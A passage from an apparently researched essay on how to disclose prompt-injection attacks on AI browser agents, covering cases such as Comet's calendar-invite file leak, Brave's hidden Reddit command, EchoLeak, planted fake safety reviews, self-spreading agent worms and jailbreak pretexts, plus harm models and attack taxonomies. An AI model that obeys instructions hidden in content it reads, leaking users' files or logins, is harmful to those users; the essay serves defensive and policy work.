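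This was a small test on tasks chosen because the original model had failed them, although the same pattern appeared in three of the team's four set-ups. The researchers attribute this pattern to the tools rewording the same few tricks. They then rewarded an attack tool for finding new techniques, and trained the model to check whether each action served the user's request. After this training, standard injections succeeded in less than 0.5 per cent of attempts on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks.

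These results support Bargury's complaint that privately reporting one prompt after another achieves little. They also weaken the case for his alternative, because publishing a series of similar prompts would be no more useful to defenders. A vendor needs a few examples of each new technique, and it can get those from a private report.

OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, check each confirmation request carefully, and give narrow instructions instead of telling it to deal with a whole inbox. Users can follow this advice without seeing a working injection. A warning about which product is affected and what an attacker could take is enough to show them why it matters.

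### Perplexity's limit on local files

A vendor can sometimes remove the worst effect of an attack without fixing the model's tendency to obey hidden text. Zenity Labs found that a malicious calendar invitation could make Comet, an agentic browser, open files on the user's computer and send their contents to an outsider, when the user had only asked it to accept a meeting. The company called the family of attacks that included this one PleaseFix.

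Zenity reported its findings to Perplexity on 22 October 2025. On 23 January 2026, Perplexity issued a patch that blocked the agent from addresses that open local files, regardless of the prompt. Users could still open those files themselves. Four days later, Zenity found that the patch did not block another form of address leading to the same files, and Zenity extended the embargo from 90 to 120 days. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed two days later that it worked. Zenity announced the findings on 3 March, 132 days after its report.

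Zenity calls the ban on local files a "hard boundary" because ordinary code enforces it and the language model cannot override it. Perplexity also tightened Comet's rules for asking for confirmation before sensitive actions. Zenity considers that a soft boundary, which helps but is less dependable. In one version of the original attack, Comet warned the user only after the data had leaked.

The delay probably protected people. The original 90 days ran out on 20 January, three days before the first patch. If Zenity had published then, attackers would have had an account of how to steal files from any Comet user who handled a hostile invitation. Waiting an extra month to avoid that was reasonable, especially as Perplexity was cooperating. However, Zenity gave Comet users no warning for more than four months. A short notice telling them not to let Comet handle invitations from strangers would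 have helped some of them, though it would also have given attackers a hint.

When Zenity announced PleaseFix, Bargury said, "This is not a bug." He was right about the model's tendency to follow hidden instructions, which the patches did not fix. TechRadar's *The attack requires no exploit, no user clicks* mentions a second scenario, in which the same tactic took passwords from a password manager. A ban on opening local files would not by itself prevent that. But the agent's access to local files was a fault that Perplexity could correct.

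Zenity's handling of the case is consistent with Bargury's exception for architecture, but also shows how much that exception covers. OpenAI analyses attacks in terms of a source, through which an attacker influences the agent, and a sink, an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Perplexity left the source open and closed one sink. OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard takes a similar approach. It is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and then either ask the user or block the transfer. David C recommends a broader limit that would give an agent no more privileges than a stranger has while it reads that stranger's email.

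Most injections that cause serious damage use a permission that the vendor could narrow in one of these ways, so Bargury's case for immediate publication is strongest for attacks that misuse the agent's basic job. The invented safety hazard that Zendel and colleagues described is an example, since a shopping agent has to read reviews and recommend sellers.

### The argument from informed choice

Bargury also argues that people who give an agent access to their accounts are entitled to know about the risk they are taking, because the vendor has partly chosen it for them. This argument applies whether or not the flaw can be fixed. TechRadar quotes a 2026 report by Menlo in which 36 per cent of consumers had already given agents access to their email and 20 per cent to financial accounts.

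Vendors have often told users little about the safety of their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* grades agents by how much the user controls, from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. It placed Comet at levels 4 to 5, the highest of the 30 agents surveyed. After a user made a request, Comet worked without the approval steps that ChatGPT's agent required for sensitive operations, and the user could not easily intervene before it finished. The survey found no published safety evaluation of Comet as an agent and concluded that it had "minimal safety disclosure" despite its high autonomy.

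Comet was an extreme case of a common problem. Of the 30 agents, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and for the five browser agents the authors found no public information in 24 of 40 safety-related fields. They used only public sources and what developers told them up to the end of 2025, so a blank field doesn't prove that a company did no testing. Trail of Bits, for example, had audited Comet but had not yet published the audit.

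When a vendor publishes so little, reports by outsiders may be the only evidence users have. This is a strong reason to publish what an attacker can make an agent do, even if the vendor has no solution, but a much weaker reason to publish the text of the attack. Bargury is probably right that a vivid example persuades people better than a general warning, but a video of an agent sending out a private file is vivid enough.

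Informed choice also has limits as a defence of publication. It does little for bystanders or for users who never see the report, and employees may have to use the browser their employer selects. A vendor could better inform users by publishing how often attacks succeed against each product in each setting, as Anthropic has begun to do. Researchers would then have less need to prove again that an agent can be hijacked, and could concentrate on attacks that the vendor's tests missed.

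### Matching disclosure to what the vendor can change

Researchers can choose how to disclose an attack by asking what change by the vendor would stop the harm, whatever the hidden text said.

If ordinary engineering can remove a fault, coordinated disclosure with the usual embargo makes sense. Perplexity's first patch left a fault of this kind because it didn't cover one form of address. A researcher can check whether the code lets the agent open an address in that form.

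Sometimes a vendor cannot stop the model from being manipulated but can limit the effects, for example by keeping the agent away from local files. The researcher should then delay publication only if the vendor promises a specific limit by a specific date, rather than general improvements to the model, and should extend the embargo only if the vendor is making progress. If users can protect themselves in the meantime, they should get an early warning that describes the danger without revealing the method. If the vendor refuses to add a limit because it would remove a useful feature, or rejects the report because it considers the flaw unfixable, the researcher has no repair to wait for, and users should hear about the vendor's decision.

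The inherent weakness is that a language model may obey text it was only supposed to read. Researchers have no reason to delay disclosing that a product has this weakness, or which accounts and actions it puts at risk. They should still privately report a new technique for exploiting it and wait a short, fixed time before publishing, perhaps a few weeks, because the vendor may be able to retrain the model or add a check. They should publish on the agreed date even if the attack still works occasionally. A new wording of a known technique needs no delay and is usually not worth publishing.

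One discovery may call for more than one of these approaches. In October 2025, Zenity could have warned people that Comet might obey instructions hidden in a calendar invitation, while keeping the method of reaching their files private until Perplexity had blocked it.

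## What publication gives attackers, and how much detail to release

If users are warned but the method is kept private, other researchers can't check the result or test a defence. Withholding the method is worthwhile only if the details would help attackers a good deal, and that varies from one flaw to another.

### A simple model of the harm

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that attackers succeed against a fraction *a* of exposed users each week, that *N* people are exposed, and that they stay exposed for *T* weeks. The expected number of victims is then about *a* × *N* × *T*. With 0 standing for silence and 1 for publication, publication lowers the harm only if

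*a*₁ · *N*₁ · *T*₁ < *a*₀ · *N*₀ · *T*₀

Publication tends to raise *a*, because more attackers learn the method. It may lower *N*, if some users stop using the product or log out of their accounts, and it may shorten *T*, if the vendor hurries.

| Case | Successes a week per million exposed users (*a*) | Exposed users (*N*) | Weeks exposed (*T*) | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixable flaw, silence | 2 | 1,000,000 | 40 | 80 |
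| Fixable flaw, full publication | 10 | 800,000 | 4 | 32 |
| Lasting flaw, silence | 2 | 1,000,000 | 52 | 104 |
| Lasting flaw, full publication | 10 | 800,000 | 52 | 416 |
| Lasting flaw, warning without the method | 2.2 | 800,000 | 52 | 92 |

Publishing the fixable flaw makes attacks five times as frequent but still prevents most of the harm, because the vendor fixes it in four weeks instead of 40. Rearranging the inequality shows that publication helps as long as *a*₁/*a*₀ is smaller than (*N*₀/*N*₁) × (*T*₀/*T*₁), which here is 1.25 × 10, or 12.5.

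A private report may lead to even fewer victims. If the repair takes ten weeks, there are 20. Private reporting results in fewer victims than immediate publication as long as the repair takes less than 16 weeks. The customary 90 days (about 13 weeks) is within that limit, but might not be with other numbers.

For the lasting flaw, *T* is the same on both sides and cancels out. If a fifth of users protect themselves, that offsets only a 25 per cent rise in attacks. Offsetting a fivefold rise would require 80 per cent of users to protect themselves, and a blog post is unlikely to persuade that many. A warning that leaves out the method is slightly better than silence, because it protects as many people as full publication does and adds few attacks.

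Prompt injection as a whole resembles the lasting case, but a vendor can end a particular effect of it, as Perplexity did when it blocked Comet from accessing local files. For that effect, *T* can be short.

The model treats all attacks as equally harmful, although a stolen password usually does more harm than a misleading summary. It holds *a* constant, but attackers might rush to use a new method and then move on. It covers only one product, but an account of an attack on Comet may also help attackers against rival browsers whose vendors have not started on a fix. It also omits longer-term benefits, such as the care a vendor takes when it expects researchers to publish. And someone who objects to endangering some users in order to warn others will still object even if the total is lower.

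### When publication helps defenders more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain why publication helps attackers more than defenders in some fields and less in others. They wrote after OpenAI temporarily held back the largest version of GPT-2, a model that generates text, and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from software security. OpenAI's critics also borrowed from software security, arguing that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed one to study. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons from software flaws would carry over to AI research.

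They argue that a publication gives little to attackers who could have found the knowledge themselves, or who can't understand and apply it. They say the attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a method but not to discover it. In the model, *a*₁ is much larger than *a*₀ when many potential attackers are in that zone.

Publication helps defenders more when they did not already know of the problem, when it leads many more people to work on the problem, when a good solution exists, and when that solution can easily reach everyone who needs it. Publishing software flaws tends to help defenders because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a harder case, in which a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key.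 The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which is expensive for a hotel, so many buildings would have remained exposed after publication.

Attacks on AI agents fall between these examples. A repair on the vendor's own servers can reach every user at once, which is even better than a software update. But a model's tendency to obey text it was only meant to read is closer to the master key, because the weakness is part of what makes the product useful. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security. That seems right for an agent's model but too pessimistic for the browser around it.

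They also point out that a warning is redundant when there is a single obvious way to misuse a technology. A browser vendor in 2026 already knows that prompt injection exists, but it may learn a lot from hearing that a calendar invitation can lead its agent to a user's files. Many users may still need the general warning, though.

Researchers often defend a publication by saying that others have published something similar or soon will. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did this when they noted that others had already identified the weakness in principle. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set this argument aside and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is sensible when several teams are about to publish the same thing, since otherwise each team can excuse itself by pointing to the others. It makes less sense for a technique that is already in print, because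 nobody can withdraw it and leaving it out may mainly inconvenience defenders.

### Attacks after the disclosure of software flaws

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and colleagues tried to measure some of these effects for ordinary software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), they used flaws recorded by CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to compare how readily vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

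If that likelihood stays constant over time, the average wait for a patch falls to about 40 per cent of what it was. If the number of exposed users also stays the same, publication reduces harm as long as attacks become less than two and a half times as frequent as before.

*Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) counted attacks on honeypots, computers that researchers connect to the internet so that attackers will reveal their methods. It compared attacks on secret flaws, public flaws without a patch, and patched flaws. On average, the patched flaws attracted the most attacks. When a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined.

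The likely explanation is that attackers study the patch to find the flaw, then attack customers who haven't installed it. This matters less for an agent that runs on its vendor's servers, because attackers receive no new code to compare with the old and no customers are left on the old version. Attackers may then learn of the flaw mainly from a researcher's post, so how much detail it includes probably matters more than it did for the software of the 2000s. The flaws in both studies also became public for many different reasons, and severe flaws may attract both publicity and attacks, so the effect of disclosure is hard to isolate.

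### Prompt injection on the live web

For agents, the closest evidence comes from searches of the web for hidden instructions. In March 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on injections its monitoring had found on live websites, describing 12 cases and 22 techniques for hiding or wording them. The report gave percentages but no total, so readers can't tell how common the attacks are.

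The largest group, 28.6 per cent, only tried to make a model produce irrelevant text. Another 14.2 per cent told it to destroy data, 9.5 per cent tried to get harmful content past an AI moderator, 8.1 per cent tried to push sites such as phishing pages up in search results or recommendations, and 6.2 per cent tried to trigger payments. Unit 42 rated the last four groups high or critical in severity, and together they make up 38 per cent.

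That share may overstate how much of the material was criminal. Unit 42 judged severity by what the text asked for, and one page in the destructive group also told visitors to stop scraping its data, so its owner may have meant it as a trap for unwanted bots. Other pages were clearly fraudulent. One of them, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, advertised glasses as part of a scam and contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertising checker approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed checker.

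Whoever wrote that page had labelled the attempts by method in the code, as if working through a checklist. The checklist could have come from published research or from a language model.

Google's study bears more directly on whether attackers copy researchers. In April 2026 Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive adds two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. According to SecurityWeek, Google searched for known injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. Many pages were false positives because researchers and teachers quote injections in papers and blog posts.

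Much of the rest was pranks, guidance for visiting agents, and attempts to influence search results or keep agents away. A few pages contained prompts meant to make an agent send out private data. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that it did not see significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as ones using the data-theft prompts researchers published in 2025. Google inferred that attackers "have yet not productionized this research at scale".

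This is the best available evidence, and it suggests that the 2025 publications did not lead to widespread copying within several months. Google searched for known patterns, so it had a good chance of finding exact copies. It was less likely to find attacks that reworded a published idea, and it would probably have missed fake reviews like those Zendel and colleagues describe, which contain no command.

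The search also left out social media, which Google reserved for a separate study. Brave's demonstration against Comet used a Reddit comment, so the search could have missed similar attacks. A public archive doesn't contain private emails or calendar invitations, so the attack Zenity found could spread without appearing in it. Attackers may also have ignored the published prompts because few people used browser agents at the time, in which case the prompts could become more attractive later.

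Google's report found 32 per cent more malicious detections in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to a summary on the article site daily.dev. At that pace, detections would triple in a year, though they started from a low level. The increase may have nothing to do with researchers' publications, since the number of agents worth attacking was also growing.

Zendel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Khodayari and colleagues that examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 11,700 pages, or about one in 100,000. About 70 per cent of the injections were in parts of the page's code that only machines read.

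Criminals have adopted the general method of indirect prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* covers two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler, a payment scam that posed as software documentation and an imitation of a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first pushed their sites up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports ten more examples that another security company, Forcepoint, found on the web, some of them aimed at fraud or the theft of access keys. Researchers had described this class of attack years before, so its use in scams is weak evidence about the effect of publishing one more payload.

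### How AI shortens the work of an attacker

Language models can now do part of the work of turning a published description into a working attack. This could enlarge the Goldilocks zone by helping people who could not write an attack from a description alone. According to daily.dev, Google expects automation to make injections cheaper and more common.

Several researchers have automated parts of the process. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, used one model to write attack text, a second to imitate how other agents would summarise it, and a third to judge whether the attack would still work. Cohen (2025), in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers*, built a tool in which a model writes hostile pages and revises them based on how a browser agent responds. A freely available model took about 41 seconds to write one sample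 attack.

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained a model to attack other models, partly on public collections of harmful requests. The training took about ten hours on a single graphics processor. It was necessary because ordinary models often refuse to write attacks. In early trials, GPT-4 refused about 85 per cent of such requests.

None of the three compared how long a person takes to turn a published description into a working attack with and without a model's help. All three were experts who had built their own equipment. Their results suggest that writing and rewording an injection is now quick, but finding a product on which it works and getting a victim's agent to read it may take much longer.

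Faster attackers don't always make publication more dangerous. If models also help attackers discover flaws without reading about them, *a*₀ rises too, and withholding a paper protects users less than it used to. The surge in AI-assisted bug reports to Google suggests that discovery is getting easier for everyone. That is a reason for shorter embargoes on flaws that a vendor can fix. It also means that describing an attack without printing it gives less protection.

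### Four levels of detail

A researcher can choose among roughly four levels of release, and can use different levels for different parts of the same work.

| Release | What an attacker still has to do | What defenders and other researchers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Class of attack only | Write an attack and find a product on which it works | Review a design for the weakness; write their own tests |
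| Redacted example | Fill in the gaps and adapt the result | Recognise the style of attack, but not repeat the experiment |
| Full payload | Place it where an agent will read it | Repeat the experiment; check a repair |
| Automated tool | Aim it at a product | Test many variations, again after every update |

Some steps between these levels help attackers more than others. For an attack in plain language, a good description of the class may be almost as useful as a finished example, because anyone can write the missing text. (Most published taxonomies provide descriptions of this kind.) For an attack that depends on an unusual encoding or an exact sequence of steps, the example provides most of the useful information. A tool keeps producing new attacks after a vendor has blocked the old ones.

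Publishing a full payload carries a risk that publishing exploit code for ordinary software does not, because an AI agent may read the article and follow the payload's instructions. Unit 42 opens its report with a notice asking agents to treat the examples as educational and not to follow the commands, but the notice is only more text, and a model may not follow it. A researcher who must print a payload can reduce this risk by breaking it up or by replacing its harmful request with a harmless one.

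### Payloads on request

Zendel and colleagues combined several levels of disclosure. They explain how an invented safety hazard in a review steers an agent, and print one shortened example of each of the three kinds of planted review they tested. They withhold the complete templates and payloads for 90 days, or longer if a vendor is working on a fix. After that, other researchers may request the material under terms that limit it to research.

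Withholding the payload set probably does little to stop attackers, because they could write their own. Each payload reads like an ordinary customer review, the paper describes its four parts, and language models helped write the originals. An attacker also needs only a few reviews. On a page with 120 reviews, four planted ones succeeded 74 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for 32.

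Defenders, however, can learn a good deal without the set. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, reduced the success rate of conventional injections from 66.0 to 10.6 per cent, but that of the planted hazards only from 60.4 to 47.1 per cent. A company that relies on such a filter can see from these figures that it needs another defence against planted hazards.

The researchers released their defence in full. It is an instruction that tells the agent to look for independent confirmation before it rejects a business on safety grounds. Across three models, it reduced the attack success rate from 68.4 to 3.6 per cent. They sent it to vendors with their private reports and printed it in the paper so that companies could use it before the payloads became available.

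Publishing a defence can also help attackers, a problem that Shevlane and Dafoe call transferability. An attacker who reads this rule could try to satisfy it by spreading the invented hazard across more accounts and websites. Zendel and colleagues did not test such an attacker. Releasing the rule still seems right, because a vendor can adopt it by adding a paragraph to the agent's prompt, while an attacker has to do more work for each deception.

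The arrangement works less well for replication. During the embargo nobody else can repeat the experiment exactly, and afterwards researchers must email one author, who was a student when he did the work, and he decides whether to give them access. A university department or conference committee could decide on requests more consistently, and would still be there after the authors had moved on.

### An agent worm without names or numbers

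Zha and Wang had stronger reasons for secrecy because they studied worms, attacks that spread from one agent to the next without further help from the attacker. An agent reads hostile text in a shared channel and saves it in its memory or task list. When the agent later consults what it saved, the text makes it post a message, which another agent reads and saves in turn. In controlled tests, the attack passed through different agent frameworks, which are software packages for building and running agents.

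This danger is greater than the simple model predicts, because every victim exposes others. Telling one competent attacker about a worm may do far more harm than revealing an attack that has to reach each user separately. The frameworks are also open source, so a fix may have to reach many separately run copies.

Zha and Wang notified the maintainers of all three affected frameworks and then published a preprint that calls the frameworks A, B and C. The preprint leaves out version numbers, file locations, payloads and scripts, which they promise to release when repairs are available or an agreed date arrives. Users of the frameworks therefore can't tell that they are at risk. Trail of Bits also left out product names, but it printed payloads.

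Their decision to leave out detailed results is harder to defend. They found 31 places where saved text could re-enter a model's input, 26 in the part that normally carries the user's request and five in the part that holds standing instructions. They report that agents' compliance with the attack was "High" for the first group and "Lower" for the second, and postpone the detailed measurements to a later version. A success rate would help an attacker very little. Without one, or even the number of attempts, readers can't judge how large the difference is or whether chance could explain it.

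The paper does describe its proposed defence, which restricts how agents reload saved text from untrusted sources and what they may do after reading it. Other researchers can check the formal argument, but they cannot confirm that the defence stops the worm until they can run the attack against it.

### Withheld prompts and a released attacker

Owiredu-Ashley made a similar choice about release, though the study tested jailbreaks rather than the hijacking of someone else's agent. The attacking model obtained harmful content in four of 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The paper describes the kinds of pretext that worked, such as presenting a request as academic research, but leaves out the successful prompts, which researchers may request.

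No vendor received a report before publication, on the grounds that such pretexts were already well known and the study had found no new technical flaw. This is the weakest part of the decision, because only the general pretext was known, not the exact prompts. Three of the four prompts worked on the first attempt, and all three judging models gave them the highest possible score. Each model received each request in only one conversation, so nobody knows how reliably the prompts work. Vendors could have measured this by running them a hundred times.

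The paper also lists the attacking model among its releases. Someone who has a model that writes such prompts on demand hardly needs the four that Owiredu-Ashley withheld. There is a reasonable case for releasing the model, since others could train a similar one cheaply and defenders need attacking models that don't refuse. But if that case is sound, withholding the prompts protects very little. It would have been more cautious to send the prompts privately to the three vendors and make the attacking model available on request.

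### Public testing tools

Cohen went further and publicly released a complete testing tool. It opens a hostile page in a browser tab, prompts the agent to summarise the page or do another task, and records whether the agent clicks a link that only a hijacked agent should click. It then uses the result to write the next page.

Defenders have good reason to want tools that generate attacks. A published payload tests only one wording, and a vendor can pass the test by blocking that wording. In Cohen's preliminary runs, developers made an agent ignore one conspicuous format for hidden commands, and a tool of this kind soon found a way to give the same command without that format. Small companies benefit most from access to such tools, because large vendors can build their own.

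The tool's safeguards mainly prevent accidents. It keeps test pages inside the user's own browser, labels each one, records network traffic and blocks pages that refer to real services. An attacker can copy the generated text to a real website, where none of these safeguards apply. Cohen lists them under responsible disclosure, but they don't include notifying the vendors whose products he tested.

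The benefit to other researchers is also uncertain, because the results are hard to interpret. The abstract reports that even the best products failed in 58 to 74 per cent of cases by the tenth round, but the conclusion describes the same analysis as "illustrative" and the decline as "projected". A formula in the paper for attacks by advanced models implies a figure of about 90 per cent for that round. Since the tool is public, others can at least run it and get their own numbers, which they couldn't do with Zha and Wang's results.

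Releasing tools is common in related research. Of the 54 papers on attacking agents that Happe and Cito audited, 21 released their code. Syros and colleagues published their attack-finding tool while the flaws it had found remained open. A tool is most dangerous at that stage because it can lead others straight to unrepaired weaknesses. Researchers could give it to the affected developers first and to everyone else after the embargo.

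Researchers can also release material that is better suited to defence than to attack. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) proposes an agent that decides about each element of a web page separately, without seeing the text of the others, and needs the user's consent to act on third-party content. Iqbal published the code with 1,091 real web pages to which he had added attacks. On these pages, 73.1 per cent of the attacks got through a conventional planner. Only 12.8 per cent got through Iqbal's planner, and each of those led only to a request for the user's consent.

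Iqbal assumes that an attacker can persuade the model, and limits what the agent can do afterwards. Tests of such a defence don't need especially persuasive text, so releasing them helps attackers less than releasing a collection of the most successful injections would. Cohen's detection method suggests another way to give attackers less help. A test page with an instruction to click a harmless link can show that an agent obeys strangers, but an attacker who wanted to use it to steal mail would still have to work out the rest of the attack.

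## How a threat taxonomy classifies an attack

A researcher who publishes only the class of an attack has to decide which class it belongs to. The class depends on the taxonomy, and the same attack can have unrelated labels in two taxonomies.

### Building a taxonomy

Anyone who builds a taxonomy has to choose what to sort by. Brave's first attack on Comet, in which a hidden Reddit comment made the agent send a login code to a stranger, could receive any of these labels:

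| Sorted by | Label for the Comet attack | Who can use the label |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Text that a stranger posted on a reputable website | Anyone deciding which pages an agent may read |
| Mechanism | A plain command | Model providers, who can train a model to ignore such text |
| Component at fault | A browser that mixes page text with the user's request | The browser vendor |
| Effect | Account takeover | Security teams ranking their risks |

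All four labels are correct, but a security team that reads only "account takeover" learns that the attack is serious and nothing about how to stop it. A vendor that reads only "plain command" can't tell what the attacker gained.

Each class next needs a rule for what analysts should look for and how they should settle borderline cases. For example, a user can't see white text on a white page, but a model reads it as ordinary text. PIAtlas, the taxonomy of prompt injections in *SoK*, treats this as a matter of delivery, and counts text as obfuscated only if it is still disguised in the model's input, as it is with invisible characters. Another taxonomy could reasonably count the white text as obfuscated too. Without a rule, two analysts might label the same page differently.

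The builder then tests the rules on known attacks, preferably ones that weren't used to write the rules. The taxonomy has a gap if an attack fits no class, and its classes overlap if a single feature fits two of them.

A taxonomy's classes of attack can come from a collection of known cases or from a theory of how the system works. Using cases keeps the taxonomy close to what people have observed, but leaves it with the same gaps as the collection. A taxonomy based on a theory can include attacks that nobody has tried yet, though it is only as good as the theory's description of the system.

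### Four trust zones and four violations

Trail of Bits started from the system. It listed the tools that agentic browsers give their agents and asked where each tool moves data. It divides the system into four trust zones:

- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the other material the agent works from
- third-party servers, mainly the language model when another company runs it
- browsing origins, meaning the websites a person uses, each a separate zone with its own private data
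- the external network, which includes attackers' pages and files.

A violation is a movement of data between zones without adequate control.

| Violation | What moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Untrusted material enters the chat context | The agent reads a hostile page |
| Context in | Private data from a website enters the chat context | The agent opens the user's mail |
| Reverse context in | Data from the chat context changes the user's state on a website | The agent logs the user in to an account |
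| Context out | Data from the chat context leaves in an outside request | The agent opens an address that contains the data |

Serious attacks usually combine several violations. Brave's attack on Comet combines injection (the comment), context in (the email address and login code) and context out (their transfer to the attacker).

In one of its demonstrations, Trail of Bits put a login link for an attacker's account on a hostile page. When the user asked for a summary, the agent opened the link and silently logged the user in to that account. The agent itself leaked nothing, but the user might later enter private information there. This attack combines "injection" with "reverse context in".

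Zendel and colleagues planted an invented safety hazard in a false review. This attack needs only injection if the agent does no more than give bad advice.

A safeguard can stop an attack by removing one of the parts it combines. Trail of Bits suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser that doesn't share the user's cookies, which removes context in and reverse context in. The theft from Comet would fail because the agent wouldn't be logged in to the mailbox. The silent login would affect only the separate browser. The false review would still work. A major drawback is that the agent could no longer do tasks in the user's accounts.

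A more flexible proposal extends the same-origin policy to the agent. The browser keeps a list of the origins whose content has entered the chat. If the list is empty, the agent may make requests freely. If it contains one origin, the agent may contact only that origin, and if it contains more than one, the agent may contact none. Trail of Bits presents the rule as a remedy for "context out", but it would stop the Comet attack earlier. After reading a Reddit page, the agent could contact only Reddit, so it could not open the mailbox or follow a login link to another site. The rule would also prevent an agent from visiting two shops to compare their prices.

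Another of the demonstrations exposes a gap in the proposal. Trail of Bits sent a user a hostile direct message on Instagram, and when the user asked for a summary, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other messages. One way to get this data out was through Instagram's own chat. The attacker's text and the private data share an origin there, so a rule that permits requests to Instagram would not stop the leak.

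That attack also shows that the definitions need work. Trail of Bits labels it "injection" and "context out" but not "context in", although the agent fetched private data from a website. "Context in" may be meant only for data from a second site, but the definition doesn't say so. The scheme also lacks a zone for the user's computer. Zenity's calendar invitation, which made Comet read local files, comes closest to "context in", but that label covers data from websites.

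### Thirteen types in four layers

Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, started from collected cases. They reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, noted the main attack in each, and merged 23 candidate categories into 13 over three rounds. They then sorted these types by the part of the agent in which the vulnerability arises:

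- The perception layer takes in material from users, documents and tools. Its vulnerabilities include prompt injection and jailbreaking.
- The brain layer reasons and plans. Attackers can manipulate its reasoning or replace its goals.
- The action layer uses tools and runs code. Its vulnerabilities include tool manipulation and escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the code.
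- The interaction layer handles communication with other agents and shared resources, where an attacker might forge a message or impersonate an agent.

The theft from Comet and the silent login both count as indirect prompt injection in the perception layer, with tool manipulation as a later effect. A vendor can learn from the shared label that both attacks begin with hostile input, but not that only one needs a way to send data out. The false review is harder to classify because the definition of indirect prompt injection refers to malicious instructions, and the review contains none. Manipulation of reasoning in the brain layer probably fits better.

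The boundaries between the 13 attack types are not entirely firm. Hossain and colleagues mention poisoned web pages both under indirect prompt injection and as an attack on the agent's environment in the interaction layer, so the Comet attack fits both types. Their tables also list different numbers of types (15, 14 and 13), and one table puts knowledge base poisoning in the interaction layer while another puts it in the brain layer.

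The sorting rule also affects their statistics. They found perception-layer vulnerabilities in 56 papers and action-layer vulnerabilities in only four. Because they file an attack under the layer where it starts, a theft that begins with a web page and ends with a misused tool may count only as perception. A paper could count under several layers, so the rule doesn't fully explain the difference, but they would probably have counted more research on actions if they had sorted attacks by effect.

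### PIAtlas and the wording of an attack

Stavros Damianakis and Konstantinos Psounis, who created PIAtlas, distinguish three aspects of an injected text: the request (what the attacker wants), the delivery (how the text reaches the model), and the construction (how the attacker builds the text to make the model comply). PIAtlas classifies only the construction.

*SoK* describes a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions, each of which depends on a different part of the text. An attacker can change any of these parts without changing the request, which gives six classes of attack. The paper pairs each class with defences aimed at it.

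| Class | What the attacker changes | A defence aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The command itself | Detecting when the agent drifts from its task |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source of the text | Marking untrusted text clearly |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | Decoding text before filtering it |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Checking claims of authority outside the prompt |
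| Scenario framing | The situation in which the model thinks it is acting | Limits on the roles a model may adopt |
| Output coercion | The form of the answer | Checking the output |

The classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. An attack can belong to several classes, because analysts label each relevant piece of text. They apply the tests in a fixed order, beginning with obfuscation because the other tests need readable text. A plain command that passes no other test counts only as instruction manipulation.

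Damianakis and Psounis put the Comet attack in that last group. Its text was a direct order, and the ingenuity was in the delivery, which hid the order behind a Reddit spoiler tag. They contrast attacks like this with EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data. EchoLeak's instructions addressed the human recipient, which helped them pass a filter, and gave a false compliance reason. EchoLeak therefore combines instruction manipulation with social engineering.

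Extended from browsers to office assistants, Trail of Bits' scheme classifies EchoLeak and the Comet attack the same way, as a combination of injection, context in and context out. A limit on outgoing data could stop either attack. However, a filter that recognises the Comet attack's instruction on Reddit could still miss EchoLeak's email, and only PIAtlas shows why.

A description of the silent login's effect is not enough to classify it in PIAtlas. Two pages could make an agent open the same link but belong to different classes, if one used a direct order and the other a fake system notice. A researcher who withholds a payload therefore has to supply the PIAtlas label, because readers cannot work it out.

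The false review may fall outside PIAtlas, which assumes that every injection gives an instruction. The review makes no request and leaves the agent to draw its own conclusion. PIAtlas does include false claims about the real world under social engineering, but only as reasons to comply with a request.

| Attack | Trail of Bits | Hossain and colleagues | PIAtlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a login code from Comet | Injection, context in, context out | Indirect prompt injection, then tool manipulation | Instruction manipulation |
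| Silent login to an attacker's account | Injection, reverse context in | Indirect prompt injection, then tool manipulation | Depends on the wording |
| False safety hazard in a review | Injection | Probably manipulation of reasoning | Social engineering, if it counts at all |

### The lists from MITRE, OWASP and Microsoft

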